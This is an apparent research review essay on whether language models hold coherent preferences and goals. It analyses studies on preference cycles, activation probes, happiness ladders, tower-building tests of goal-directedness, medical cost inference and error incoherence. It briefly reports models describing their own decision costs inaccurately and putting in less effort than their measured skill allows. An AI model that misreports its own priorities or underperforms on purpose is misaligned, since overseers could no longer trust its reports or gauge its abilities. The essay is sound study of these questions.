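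The economists also assumed that people have preferences and asked how accurately choices reflect them. With language models, part of the question is whether there are preferences behind the answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a paper by an MIT economist, cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average consistency scores were above 0.997 in all four areas, well above the Dutch average of 0.881. The tests aren't identical, and Andrews cautions that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and a fairly limited number of budgets. Still, GPT-3.5 is an old and weak model by current standards, and few people would conclude that it has firmer goals than a Dutch adult. It might have followed a simple rule, such as splitting the points equally every time, which would earn a perfect score.

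Andrews also points out that a developer could penalise inconsistency directly in training without specifying what the model should favour, since consistency scores require only the model's own answers. The penalty would push the model towards choices that fit some utility function, but wouldn't restrict which one. He also cites Tak and colleagues, who found that models that reason more before answering violate the axioms of expected utility less. Extra reasoning is more likely to reduce mistakes than to give a model new values, so this result favours the noise explanation, though it doesn't show that noise accounts for the differences between small and large models.

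### Do probes of internal activity settle the matter?

In an online discussion of Mazeika and colleagues' paper, one reader proposed a version of the noise explanation in which models represent an assistant character's preferences from the start, but the researchers' questions work better on larger models and produce mostly noise on small ones. In the formula, μ would stay the same and σ would fall. This would account for the fall in cycles and the rise in decisiveness, but it less easily explains the differences between the small models' rankings.

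Another reader replied that the paper's results on internal activity refuted this. When a model reads an outcome, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which add up these numbers with fitted weights:

score(x) = w₁·h₁(x) + w₂·h₂(x) + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations for outcome x. The researchers trained probes of this kind to predict both the outcome's average value and its variance. The predictions matched the models' choices more closely as model size increased, and in the largest models the probes did nearly as well as the ordinary utility model.

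The reply has some force, because if a small model had a clear ranking but failed to express it, a probe might be expected to find it. But the researchers trained and tested the probes on the model's own answers, so noise in those answers lowers the probe's measured accuracy. If a small model favours the horse over the kayak 55% of the time, the majority in a sample of 20 answers will favour the kayak about 25% of the time. A probe that had recovered the model's ranking perfectly would be marked wrong in all of those cases. Less noise would therefore raise the probe's measured accuracy even if the internal ranking stayed the same, as the noise explanation predicts.

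Probes may also memorise outcomes. A large model's activations usually contain thousands of numbers and there are only 500 outcomes, so a probe has enough weights to learn a separate score for each one. If the outcomes in the test pairs also appeared in training, the probe could use those scores even when the pairs are new. It would then be little more than a copy of the ordinary utility model, and its accuracy would rise for the same reasons. Testing probes on outcomes left out of training would avoid this.

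In reply, a participant in the discussion agreed that the probes count somewhat against the noise explanation, but raised two objections. One was that a larger model offers more probes to choose from. This is true, and Mazeika and colleagues' main graph shows the accuracy of each model's best layer, which favours models with more layers. The advantage is probably small. If chance typically moved each layer's score by one percentage point, independently of the others, picking the best of 80 layers would add about 2.4 points and picking the best of 25 would add about 2.0. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real difference would be even smaller.

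The more serious objection was that probes for values would need to improve faster with scale than probes for other properties, because larger models represent most things better. If probes for an outcome's price, its likelihood, or how much most people would like it improved as quickly as the probes for utilities, the trend would be evidence that larger models understand outcomes better, but little evidence about values in particular. Mazeika and colleagues compare their probes with the ordinary utility model, but that comparison doesn't address the objection.

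The response questioned why probes for values should improve faster than other probes. If larger models have better representations in general, their representations of value should improve too. This is a fair defence of the idea that models have values, since values and knowledge could develop together. But then the probe results don't refute the noise explanation, because the competence explanation also predicts a general improvement in representations. Faster improvement for values would have been stronger evidence, though a probe that predicts choices may still be detecting something other than the model's own values, such as what people generally approve of. Accurate prediction also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it chooses, though *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a weak causal effect in one model, Gemma 3 27B.

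## Do models contradict themselves on options they understand?

If larger models are more consistent only because they understand the options better, a model should rarely contradict itself about options it clearly understands. Ajayi and colleagues tested this in June 2026. They checked that a model could tell which of two similar outcomes was better, then looked for contradictions when it compared each with something else.

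### Seven steps of happiness

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each one into a ladder of seven steps, with the original as the fourth. One ladder is based on "A human is happy for ten minutes." The happiness lasts ten minutes on every step, and only its intensity changes. On the bottom step, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment. On the sixth, they are as happy as they have ever been, and on the seventh, they are even happier and can't help laughing, crying or smiling.

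Each model then took two tests. In the first, it saw two steps from the same ladder and picked the one it preferred. It saw each of the ladder's 21 pairs in both orders. This test was the comprehension control, because a model that nearly always picks the better step evidently understands the difference. In the second test, the model compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes from elsewhere in the list, such as saving one alligator from death. It made each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, and the researchers recorded how often it chose the step.

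Suppose a model prefers the fifth step to the fourth, the fourth step to the alligator, and the alligator to the fifth step. These preferences form a cycle. A misunderstanding of the ladder is unlikely to explain it, since the model put the two steps in the right order.

A badly written ladder could produce the same cycle, so the researchers audited theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the steps, people had marked 35 ladders for revision, and 146 ladders went into the audit. GPT-5.5 judged the ladders in three tests. A ladder passed the first if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons, and 123 ladders passed. To pass the second, GPT-5.5 had to put the ladder's seven shuffled steps in exactly the intended order, and 109 passed. In the third, GPT-5.5 judged ten times whether each move up a ladder changed only the intended property. The researchers dropped 22 ladders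 in which at least four of the six moves clearly failed this test. One hundred ladders passed all three tests.

The last test was lenient. Only nine ladders passed it outright, and the researchers kept another 115 whose results were inconclusive. So for at least 91 of the final 100 ladders, the judge didn't firmly establish that every move changes one thing.

### One dip is enough to fail

For each ladder and fixed outcome, the researchers drew a curve of how often the model chose each of the seven steps. A curve is strictly monotonic, in their terms, if it never falls:

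p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

where p₁ is the share of trials in which the model chose the lowest step, and so on. If a model chose the seven steps 5%, 15%, 30%, 55%, 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, its curve would pass. If the fifth figure were 50%, the curve would fail, because the model would choose the fifth step slightly less often than the fourth. Despite the word "strictly", ties are allowed, so a completely flat curve passes too.

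A model's score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass. Ajayi and colleagues show a failed curve from GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which compared the happiness ladder with the alligator. The curve fell between the third and fourth steps and again between the sixth and seventh.

Models chose the better step in 97.3% of direct comparisons on average, but only 59.5% of their curves passed. The table gives the results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4, from Nano (the smallest) to Standard.

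| GPT-5.4 model | Direct comparisons correct | Ladders with no errors in direct comparisons | Strictly monotonic curves | Curves with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, reasoning off | 95.8% | 24 of 100 | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Mini, reasoning off | 98.4% | 56 of 100 | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| Standard, reasoning off | 99.0% | 70 of 100 | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| Nano, reasoning on | 98.5% | 64 of 100 | 58.2% | 76.8% |
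| Mini, reasoning on | 99.2% | 79 of 100 | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Standard, reasoning on | 99.4% | 85 of 100 | 58.6% | 66.3% |

The 97.3% and 59.5% figures count different things. The first is a share of single answers, while the second is the share of curves with no dip across six moves. If each move had an independent 8.3% chance of producing a dip, 59.5% of curves would pass, since 0.917⁶ is about 0.595. If we score the direct comparisons by the same all-or-nothing standard, models got through only 54% of ladders without an error, which is no better than their score on the curves.

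The contrast disappears for Nano with reasoning off, which ordered 24 of the 100 ladders without an error and had 25.3% of its curves pass. Standard with reasoning on supports Ajayi and colleagues much better. It made no errors on 85 ladders, yet more than 40% of its curves had a dip. Contradictions remain where understanding of the ladder is near its maximum, and the competence explanation needs to account for them.

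The comprehension control tests whether a model can compare two steps side by side, but not whether it can judge one of them alone, which is harder. Someone may hear at once which of two notes is higher without being able to name either. Similarly, a model may know that great happiness beats mild happiness but have only a rough idea of how either compares with an alligator's life.

Rough judgments of this kind wouldn't look like the random noise in the utility model. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model gives nearly the same answer whenever it sees the same question with the options in the same order. The dips therefore come mostly from differences between the steps, including their wording, and repeating the question wouldn't average them out. Ajayi and colleagues stress that models contradict themselves even though they commit firmly to each choice, but at temperature 0,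 firmness mainly shows that the model gave the same answer in both orders.

Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning off, an average of 68% of curves passed on ladders about life and species, compared with 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. With reasoning on, the figures were 89%, 43% and 39%. The researchers argue that general imprecision would spread failures evenly across subjects, so models may instead be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin because religion has only one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four.

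### What reasoning changes

Turning reasoning on raised strict monotonicity by 32.9 percentage points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for Standard. Nano with reasoning also scored higher than Standard without it. I think the gains from reasoning are the most informative result in the study, because each one compares a model variant with itself. Turning reasoning on lets the model work through the question before it answers, without retraining it. That can't have given the model a new goal, so some of its coherence must come from the extra computation.

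This fits the finding in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) that models break the axioms of rational choice less often when they reason first. A model could still have had a goal all along, with reasoning helping it work out which option serves that goal. But more coherent choices aren't by themselves a sign that a new goal has appeared.

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both ways. Five improved, though Claude Opus 4.6 gained only about 4 points and Nemotron-3-Super about 2. The sixth, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

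Another problem is that the measure passes flat curves. A model that chose the alligator over every step would get a perfect score without responding to the ladder at all. It might be coherent, since one can reasonably value an animal's life above any ten minutes of happiness, but its curve provides almost no test of coherence. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score in the study, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, so at least 22% of its curves passed without one.

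For all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning raised strict monotonicity but made significant upward trends less common, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. Another test supports this. The researchers predicted each model's choices from the step and the fixed outcome, and scored the predictions from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Reasoning raised Nano's score from 0.854 to 0.943. But the score also rose, from 0.615 to 0.679, when the researchers shuffled the step numbers so that only the fixed outcome could help. The advantage of knowing the step therefore grew by just 0.025 for Nano. It grew by 0.038 for Standard and shrank slightly for Mini. Reasoning clearly removed dips, but there is much less evidence that it made the models more sensitive to what varies along the ladders.

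### The model without assistant training

GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, had the lowest score in the study, 10.1%. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the same family that did have assistant training, scored about 70 points higher. Ajayi and colleagues see this as strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of many characters and that later training selects among them.

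I doubt that this number can support that conclusion. The researchers scored the base model from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, whereas the other models had to write an answer. If those probabilities went into the curves unrounded, there would be almost no ties, and a fall from 0.613 to 0.612 would count as a failure. Seven random numbers with no ties are in rising order once in 5,040 tries on average, so 10.1% would be far above chance. An appendix suggests that the base model's curves trend strongly in the wrong direction, but 87.4% of them had a significant upward trend, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The researchers also report no direct-comparison accuracy for this model, so there is no control for whether it understood the options.

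By contrast, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and found that they generally satisfied transitivity. The only violations were in versions with chat or instruction training.

### Why size made so little difference

Larger GPT-5.4 models were better at ordering the steps of a ladder, but Mini had more monotonic curves than Standard, with or without reasoning. The small models Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B scored about the same as Standard with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge from capability, although other researchers found fewer cycles in more capable models.

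They suspect distillation is involved. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and this might give the small model more orderly preferences than the larger one has. The study doesn't test this idea. If it is right, comparing three sizes of GPT-5.4 can't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI also trained them differently.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because a curve can dip without producing a cycle. If a model chooses the fourth step over the alligator 90% of the time and the fifth step over it 80% of the time, the curve fails because it dips. But the model still prefers both steps to the alligator, so a researcher counting cycles in majority choices would find none. A cycle appears only if the dip takes the curve below 50%.

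Position bias has opposite effects on the two measures. A model that always answers "A" chooses every step half the time when averaged over both orders, so all its curves are flat and it scores 100% on strict monotonicity. The same bias produces many cycles in raw answers like those Wang and colleagues counted. Larger models tend to have less position bias, so they gain an advantage there that they don't get on the ladders. Position bias can't account for all of the small models' success, since 81.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's curves had a significant upward trend.

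The similarity of the options also matters. A list that includes kayaks and asteroid impacts contains many easy pairs, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are nearly alike. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested language models as judges of texts that people had already rated. Swapping the order of two texts changed a judge's choice mostly when their ratings were similar. Most violations of transitivity in the study involved ties. For example, a judge might call A and B tied, and B and C tied, but still choose between A and C. Judges that violated transitivity more often also tended to change their choice more often when the order was swapped (a correlation of 0.928). Many small dips on the ladders could reflect similar indecision, which would make them weak evidence of conflicting values.

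Pooling more answers can make the same model look much more consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) checks whether models assign higher utility to saving more people or animals. The average rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility was 0.9998, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each of those utilities draws on many comparisons, while each ladder curve uses a single fixed outcome. Numbers are also easier to put in order than descriptions of happiness, and Ajayi and colleagues deliberately left out outcomes that differ only in quantity.

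Averaging can even create an order that wasn't in the separate answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used twelve sets of questions to ask five models which of two moral violations was worse. A model's majority choices fit a single ranking in only 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set. After they averaged each model's answers across the twelve sets, four of the five models had a ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

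### The same test on facts

A second control is to check whether models become more consistent about facts at the same rate as they do about preferences. The answer to a factual question like "Which is heavier, an anvil or a piano?" doesn't depend on what the model favours. If larger models form fewer cycles about weight as well as about what they prefer, general competence could explain both trends. But if preferences become consistent much faster than facts, competence alone won't explain the difference.

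Models contradict themselves on factual questions. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The smallest models did barely better than chance, and accuracy rose with size. But models often chose the river they had separately estimated to be shorter, and they would have been more accurate if they had followed their estimates. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave better estimates than some much larger models that beat them in the comparisons. The larger models were better at using what they knew, and step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap.

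This is close to what happened on the ladders. A model has the relevant knowledge, fails to apply it in a forced choice, and does better when it can reason first. Since this also happens with rivers, the pattern on the ladders doesn't necessarily mean that a model's values conflict.

Larger models aren't reliably more consistent about facts either. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models to put dates and places in order, then estimated what share of the answers contradicted a single order. On three sets of dates, the share was between 1% and 14% for GPT-4o, between 24% and 27% for Llama 3 8B, and between 21% and 63% for Qwen3-235B, which is far larger than Llama 3 8B.

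A model can also be consistently wrong. Wolfram and Schein found in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* that GPT-4o repeated the same factual mistakes when they changed the phrasing or the language, though its answers often changed when the prompts were substantially different. So stable answers to reworded questions don't have to come from a value.

Chawla and colleagues come closest to running the full control. They gave seven models the same kind of pairwise test on two factual subjects (city populations and isotope half-lives) and two subjective ones (which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit).

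Their measure uses groups of three options. If a model follows a single ranking with independent random noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60%, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged these shortfalls, then subtracted the average they would expect from one noisy ranking. The table lists the excess in percentage points, with prompt wording and option order held fixed.

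| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 | – | 1.7 | 8.6 |

These figures don't support the idea that values generally become consistent faster than facts. From the older, smaller Gemma to the newer, larger one, the excess fell by more than half on moral choices and by about a quarter on half-lives. But from the older Qwen to the newer one, it fell almost to zero on city populations and more than doubled on moral choices. Subjective questions also aren't always less consistent than factual ones. Moral choices had the largest excess in six of the seven models, but jokes usually had a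 smaller excess than half-lives.

Comparing the seven models doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because they come from different developers and generations, and some reason before answering. The measure also subtracts ordinary random noise, which larger models may reduce. A model whose choices are all close to 50–50 has little room for large shortfalls, so it can have a low excess without having a clear ranking.

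The factual tests weaken Ajayi and colleagues' argument that imprecision should spread failures evenly. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, 13.8% of the triples that included Denver violated the rule, compared with 5.7% overall. If factual confusion can cluster around one city, confusion about the options could also cluster around religion or personal freedom.

A cleaner study would compare several sizes of one model, all trained in the same way, on tests of weights and preferences that are equally difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smallest model forms cycles in 12% of triples on both tests, and the largest forms cycles in 2% of triples about weights. If the largest model's rate for preferences is also about 2%, general competence is enough to explain the improvement. A rate of 0.5% would mean that something else had made its preferences more consistent, but this could be assistant training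 or a steadier persona as easily as a unified goal. A rate of 7% would mean that its preferences were less consistent than its judgments about weights, which might happen if it had learned conflicting values from its training text.

Researchers could also build factual ladders. For instance, they could describe a suitcase packed a little more heavily at each of seven steps and compare every step with fixed objects such as an anvil and a Labrador. Nobody knows what score to expect on such ladders. If models also scored about 60% on them, the 59.5% average for preferences would not be evidence that their values are less coherent than their judgments of weight.

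## How can ability be separated from goal pursuit?

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats ability as a confounder because consistent failure may only reflect what a model can't do, so it doesn't prove that the model has no goal. Success is ambiguous too, because a model may do well at whatever it is told to do without favouring any of those tasks. One remedy is to measure a model's skills or beliefs separately, then check how it uses them.

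### Skill at the parts, effort on the whole

Some earlier measures of goal-directedness were based on how well a goal predicts behaviour. They would rate a mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze as fully directed at cheese, and one that wanders at random as not directed at it at all. But a mouse that badly wants the cheese and can't smell it will also wander. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure has to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it.

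Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to build a measure that does. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

where R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_full is the best average result the model could get by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than chance. A clumsy model can score 1 by doing its clumsy best.

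The tests use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The heights aren't given, but the model can measure any block any number of times. Each reading is typically off by 10%, so a single reading of an 8 cm block will be off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2 cm.

To estimate R_full, the researchers gave each model the easier job of working out and reporting the height of one block, and recorded the errors. Then they simulated a builder with the same measuring skill. They took the true heights from a tower task, added a recorded error to each, picked the two blocks that now looked tallest, and noted their combined true height. They ran this simulation 10,000 times.

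With four blocks, two picked at random total 15 cm on average, and the two tallest total 17 cm. Suppose the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.2 cm (both results are invented). The model's score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. Its towers average 0.8 cm less than the 17 cm maximum. Limited measuring skill explains 0.2 cm of that gap, and the other 0.6 cm comes from the model measuring less carefully than it can.

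In another task, the model knew the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. Five blocks allow only 15 arrangements. The researchers separately tested how many arrangements a model could list, how accurately it could work out their heights, and whether it could pick the best one. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupted it. In the hardest version, it had to do all of this without being told the heights.

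Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built poor towers without taking any more.

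Taking fewer readings can also be sensible. In a different run, the same model measured four blocks once, remeasured only the two that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower. But the score depends on the towers, not the number of readings, and most models' towers fell short of what their measuring skill allowed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It calls the test mostly saturated, which means it can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than these two.

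The score seems to measure something other than skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to order, but they did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task, so their scores were lower. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they ranked in a similar order on a test of persistence, where a tower of 15 blocks kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

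Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated ceiling.

The result depends on that ceiling, which includes only the abilities that the researchers thought to test. They didn't measure the ability to decide how many readings are enough for a particular tower. They did check whether long transcripts caused the shortfall, by leading Gemini models through the measurements one block at a time in a single conversation before asking for the tower. Models generally did better this way than when they worked unguided, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. But leading a model through a task also does some of its planning for it. The researchers report from the logs that models nearly always had the right approach, though a model can correctly plan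 to measure the blocks and still be unable to judge when it has enough readings.

The ceiling will also be too low if a model holds back on the easy tasks. If it puts as little effort into measuring one block as into measuring five, the simulated builder will reflect that low effort, and the model will score 1. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to assume that short tasks require less motivation than long ones.

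The main limitation of these tests as evidence of a unified goal is that the goal always comes from the prompt, so the score is closer to a measure of diligence. A model with no priorities of its own could score 1 by carrying out every instruction as well as it can, while a model with firm priorities could score much lower if they compete with stacking blocks. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals. For example, Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their output short and finish promptly, and either habit would discourage extra readings.

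Rajcic and Søgaard raise the more general difficulty that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A mouse in a maze may want a particular piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path may fit all three. Similarly, a model may build a tall tower because it prefers tall towers or because it follows instructions. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal description fits the system. That seems too pessimistic about the tower case, because a researcher could ask for the shortest tower and see whether the model builds it. But however many tests researchers run, some other description of the goal will always fit the results.

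### Separating beliefs from costs

A doctor who treats a patient as ill may think illness is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread missing it. Her decision alone can't show which. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for their beliefs and decisions separately. In one prompt, a model read a patient's details and gave the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In another, it read the same details and either diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy or deferred the decision.

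The researchers then looked for the costs that would explain the decisions. Let c_FN be the cost of missing an illness, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_D the cost of deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected cost of each decision is

ill: (1 − p)·c_FP
healthy: p·c_FN
defer: c_D

Leaving deferral aside, "ill" is better than "healthy" when

c_FN / c_FP > (1 − p) / p

If a model assigns a 20% probability to a patient being ill and still answers "ill", it must treat a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it assigns 60%, the same answer fits any ratio above two thirds, including treating the two errors as equally bad. So a researcher who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model assigned a high probability to illness or gave extra weight to avoiding a missed illness.

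The costs also predict the probabilities at which a model's decision should change. If a missed illness costs 4, a false alarm 1 and deferring 0.5, its answer should be "healthy" when the probability of illness is below 12.5% and "ill" when it is above 50%, and it should defer in between. Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs with a standard formula that allows for random error, in which only the ratios between costs are meaningful. Their consistency score is the share of cases in which the model made the decision with the lowest expected cost, given its stated probability.

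The study tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis. It also asked each model to describe the costs it would use, in general and for a specific patient, and checked how often the model's decisions matched that description. Another test added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt before it decided, then fitted the costs again. The table shows averages across the four models.

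| Diagnosis | Matches costs inferred from decisions | Matches costs described in general | Matches costs described for the patient | Matches inferred costs, own probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural heart disease | 73.0% | 58.9% | 63.8% | 96.5% |
| Infant crying | 65.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% | 90.2% |
| Fever in children | 66.2% | 41.5% | 43.6% | 92.6% |
| Diabetes | 86.8% | 29.0% | 21.8% | 87.0% |

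With the ordinary prompt, consistency ranged from 61.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 82.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. These figures need a baseline for comparison. If a model deferred on 70% of its patients regardless of their details, a cost function that always made deferral the best option would match 70% of its decisions. Yamin and colleagues report that in some settings models almost always deferred, which pushed the inferred cost of deferring close to zero. High consistency can therefore come from a nearly constant answer, much as flat curves received the maximum score on the ladders of Ajayi and colleagues.

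The wording of the decision prompt may be partly responsible. The researchers ask the model whether it can make a decision and count "no" as a deferral. A model could answer "no" because it judges the evidence to be weak, or because assistants learn to be modest about medicine, without weighing any consequences.

Models described their own costs inaccurately. They tended to overstate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied. The decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its general description of its costs in only 24.2% of cases, while choosing at random among the three decisions would match in about a third. On diabetes, costs inferred from its decisions matched 98.6% of them, but the costs it described matched none. This could happen if a model deferred on nearly every patient but described costs under which deferring was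 never best.

The comparison favours the inferred costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they had to match. But the researchers fitted too few numbers for this advantage to explain such large gaps. The result is a reason to be cautious about asking models to explain their priorities, but it applies less to surveys like the one Mazeika and colleagues ran, because naming a cost ratio is a different task from choosing between two outcomes.

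The method also assumes that the model acts on the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities, shifting them by about 10% on average, and the median inferred cost ratio moved by no more than 2.5%. Averaging five probability estimates per patient changed the ratios by less than 2%. These are good checks against random error, but a constant distortion would be harder to spot. For example, if a model states 10% whenever it acts on 20%, and switches from "healthy" to "ill" at a stated 10%, the researchers will infer a cost ratio of 9, when the ratio behind its decisions is 4.

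When models were given their own probabilities in the prompt, they deferred less, so deferring appeared more costly to them. Their consistency rose to between 85.0% for Llama 4 Scout and 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. A chooser with a fixed belief and fixed costs should have decided as before, because the prompt added only a number it had already produced.

Supplying the correct probability had a similar side effect. The researchers predicted how much each model's losses would fall if its beliefs improved and its costs stayed the same, and these predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual changes. When they allowed the costs to change as well, the correlation rose to 0.75.

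This looks like context-dependent values, with weights that shift when a number appears in the prompt. It could also reflect competence. A model has to turn a patient's details into a probability and then turn that probability into a decision, and it may do the second step much better once the probability is written down. Models also more readily say that they can decide when they are given an estimate.

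Models also adjusted their decisions when the prompt specified the costs, usually in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. The inferred costs are therefore useful for checking whether a model follows instructions, but they are weaker evidence of its own priorities. A model trained on a lot of medical writing could reproduce doctors' caution without sharing their concerns.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

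A third approach looks at how a model's errors are distributed. If a model pursued the wrong goal competently, its failures should keep leading to the same place. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

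Incoherence = total variance / total error

with both totals taken over a set of questions. It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if all the error is scatter. This is a different property from preference coherence, which concerns cycles, and the revised paper calls it "error-incoherence" to avoid confusion.

Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers B with probability q and A the rest of the time. Using squared error, its total error is 2q, its squared bias is 2q² and its variance is 2q(1 − q), so its incoherence on that question is

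2q(1 − q) / 2q = 1 − q

If a model always gives the wrong answer B to a question, its incoherence is 0. Its incoherence is 50% if it answers B half the time, and 90% if it answers B one time in ten. A model that is nearly always right will therefore look very incoherent on this question. The researchers know that the measure describes the type of error and not its amount.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on GPQA, MMLU, multiple-choice safety questions, and SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software and unit tests check the result. They collected about 30 answers to each question. On every task, incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

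Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain why errors are more scattered in longer attempts. To control for this, the researchers split the answers to each GPQA question at that question's median reasoning length, and did the same for SWE-bench with the number of actions. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the errors were more scattered in the longer half.

That rules out the simplest objection, that long answers merely come from hard questions, but it doesn't show that reasoning longer makes a model less coherent. For some questions, a long argument can support several answers where a short one can support only one, so longer answers would vary more whichever model wrote them. A model may also reason for longer because it is already wavering. That would fit the finding that incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave the models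 a larger reasoning budget.

Pooling answers lowers incoherence, as it does cycle counts, because averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias and variance contribute equally at first, averaging ten answers cuts incoherence from 50% to 9%. Hägele and colleagues found that pooling lowered incoherence for o4-mini on GPQA.

### What happens as models grow

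The results for model size are mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size. The researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy, and in their revised summary they call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent.

Growing ability could produce both trends without the model gaining or losing a goal. Suppose a small model gives the same wrong answer to a hard question 90% of the time, and a larger one does so 50% of the time. By the formula above, incoherence rises from 10% to 50% because the larger model has partly learned the answer. Once a model gets an easy question right every time, that question adds nothing to either total. The remaining errors on easy questions may then mostly be ones the model makes every time, such as a fact it has learned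 wrongly, in which case incoherence falls.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser. An optimiser is a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so scatter made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

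*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. The small networks missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path to it, and nobody thinks they were deliberately aiming elsewhere. The experiment supports this objection, since every example in the training data came from an optimiser with the right objective. The critique also notes that a broken model counts as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same answer.

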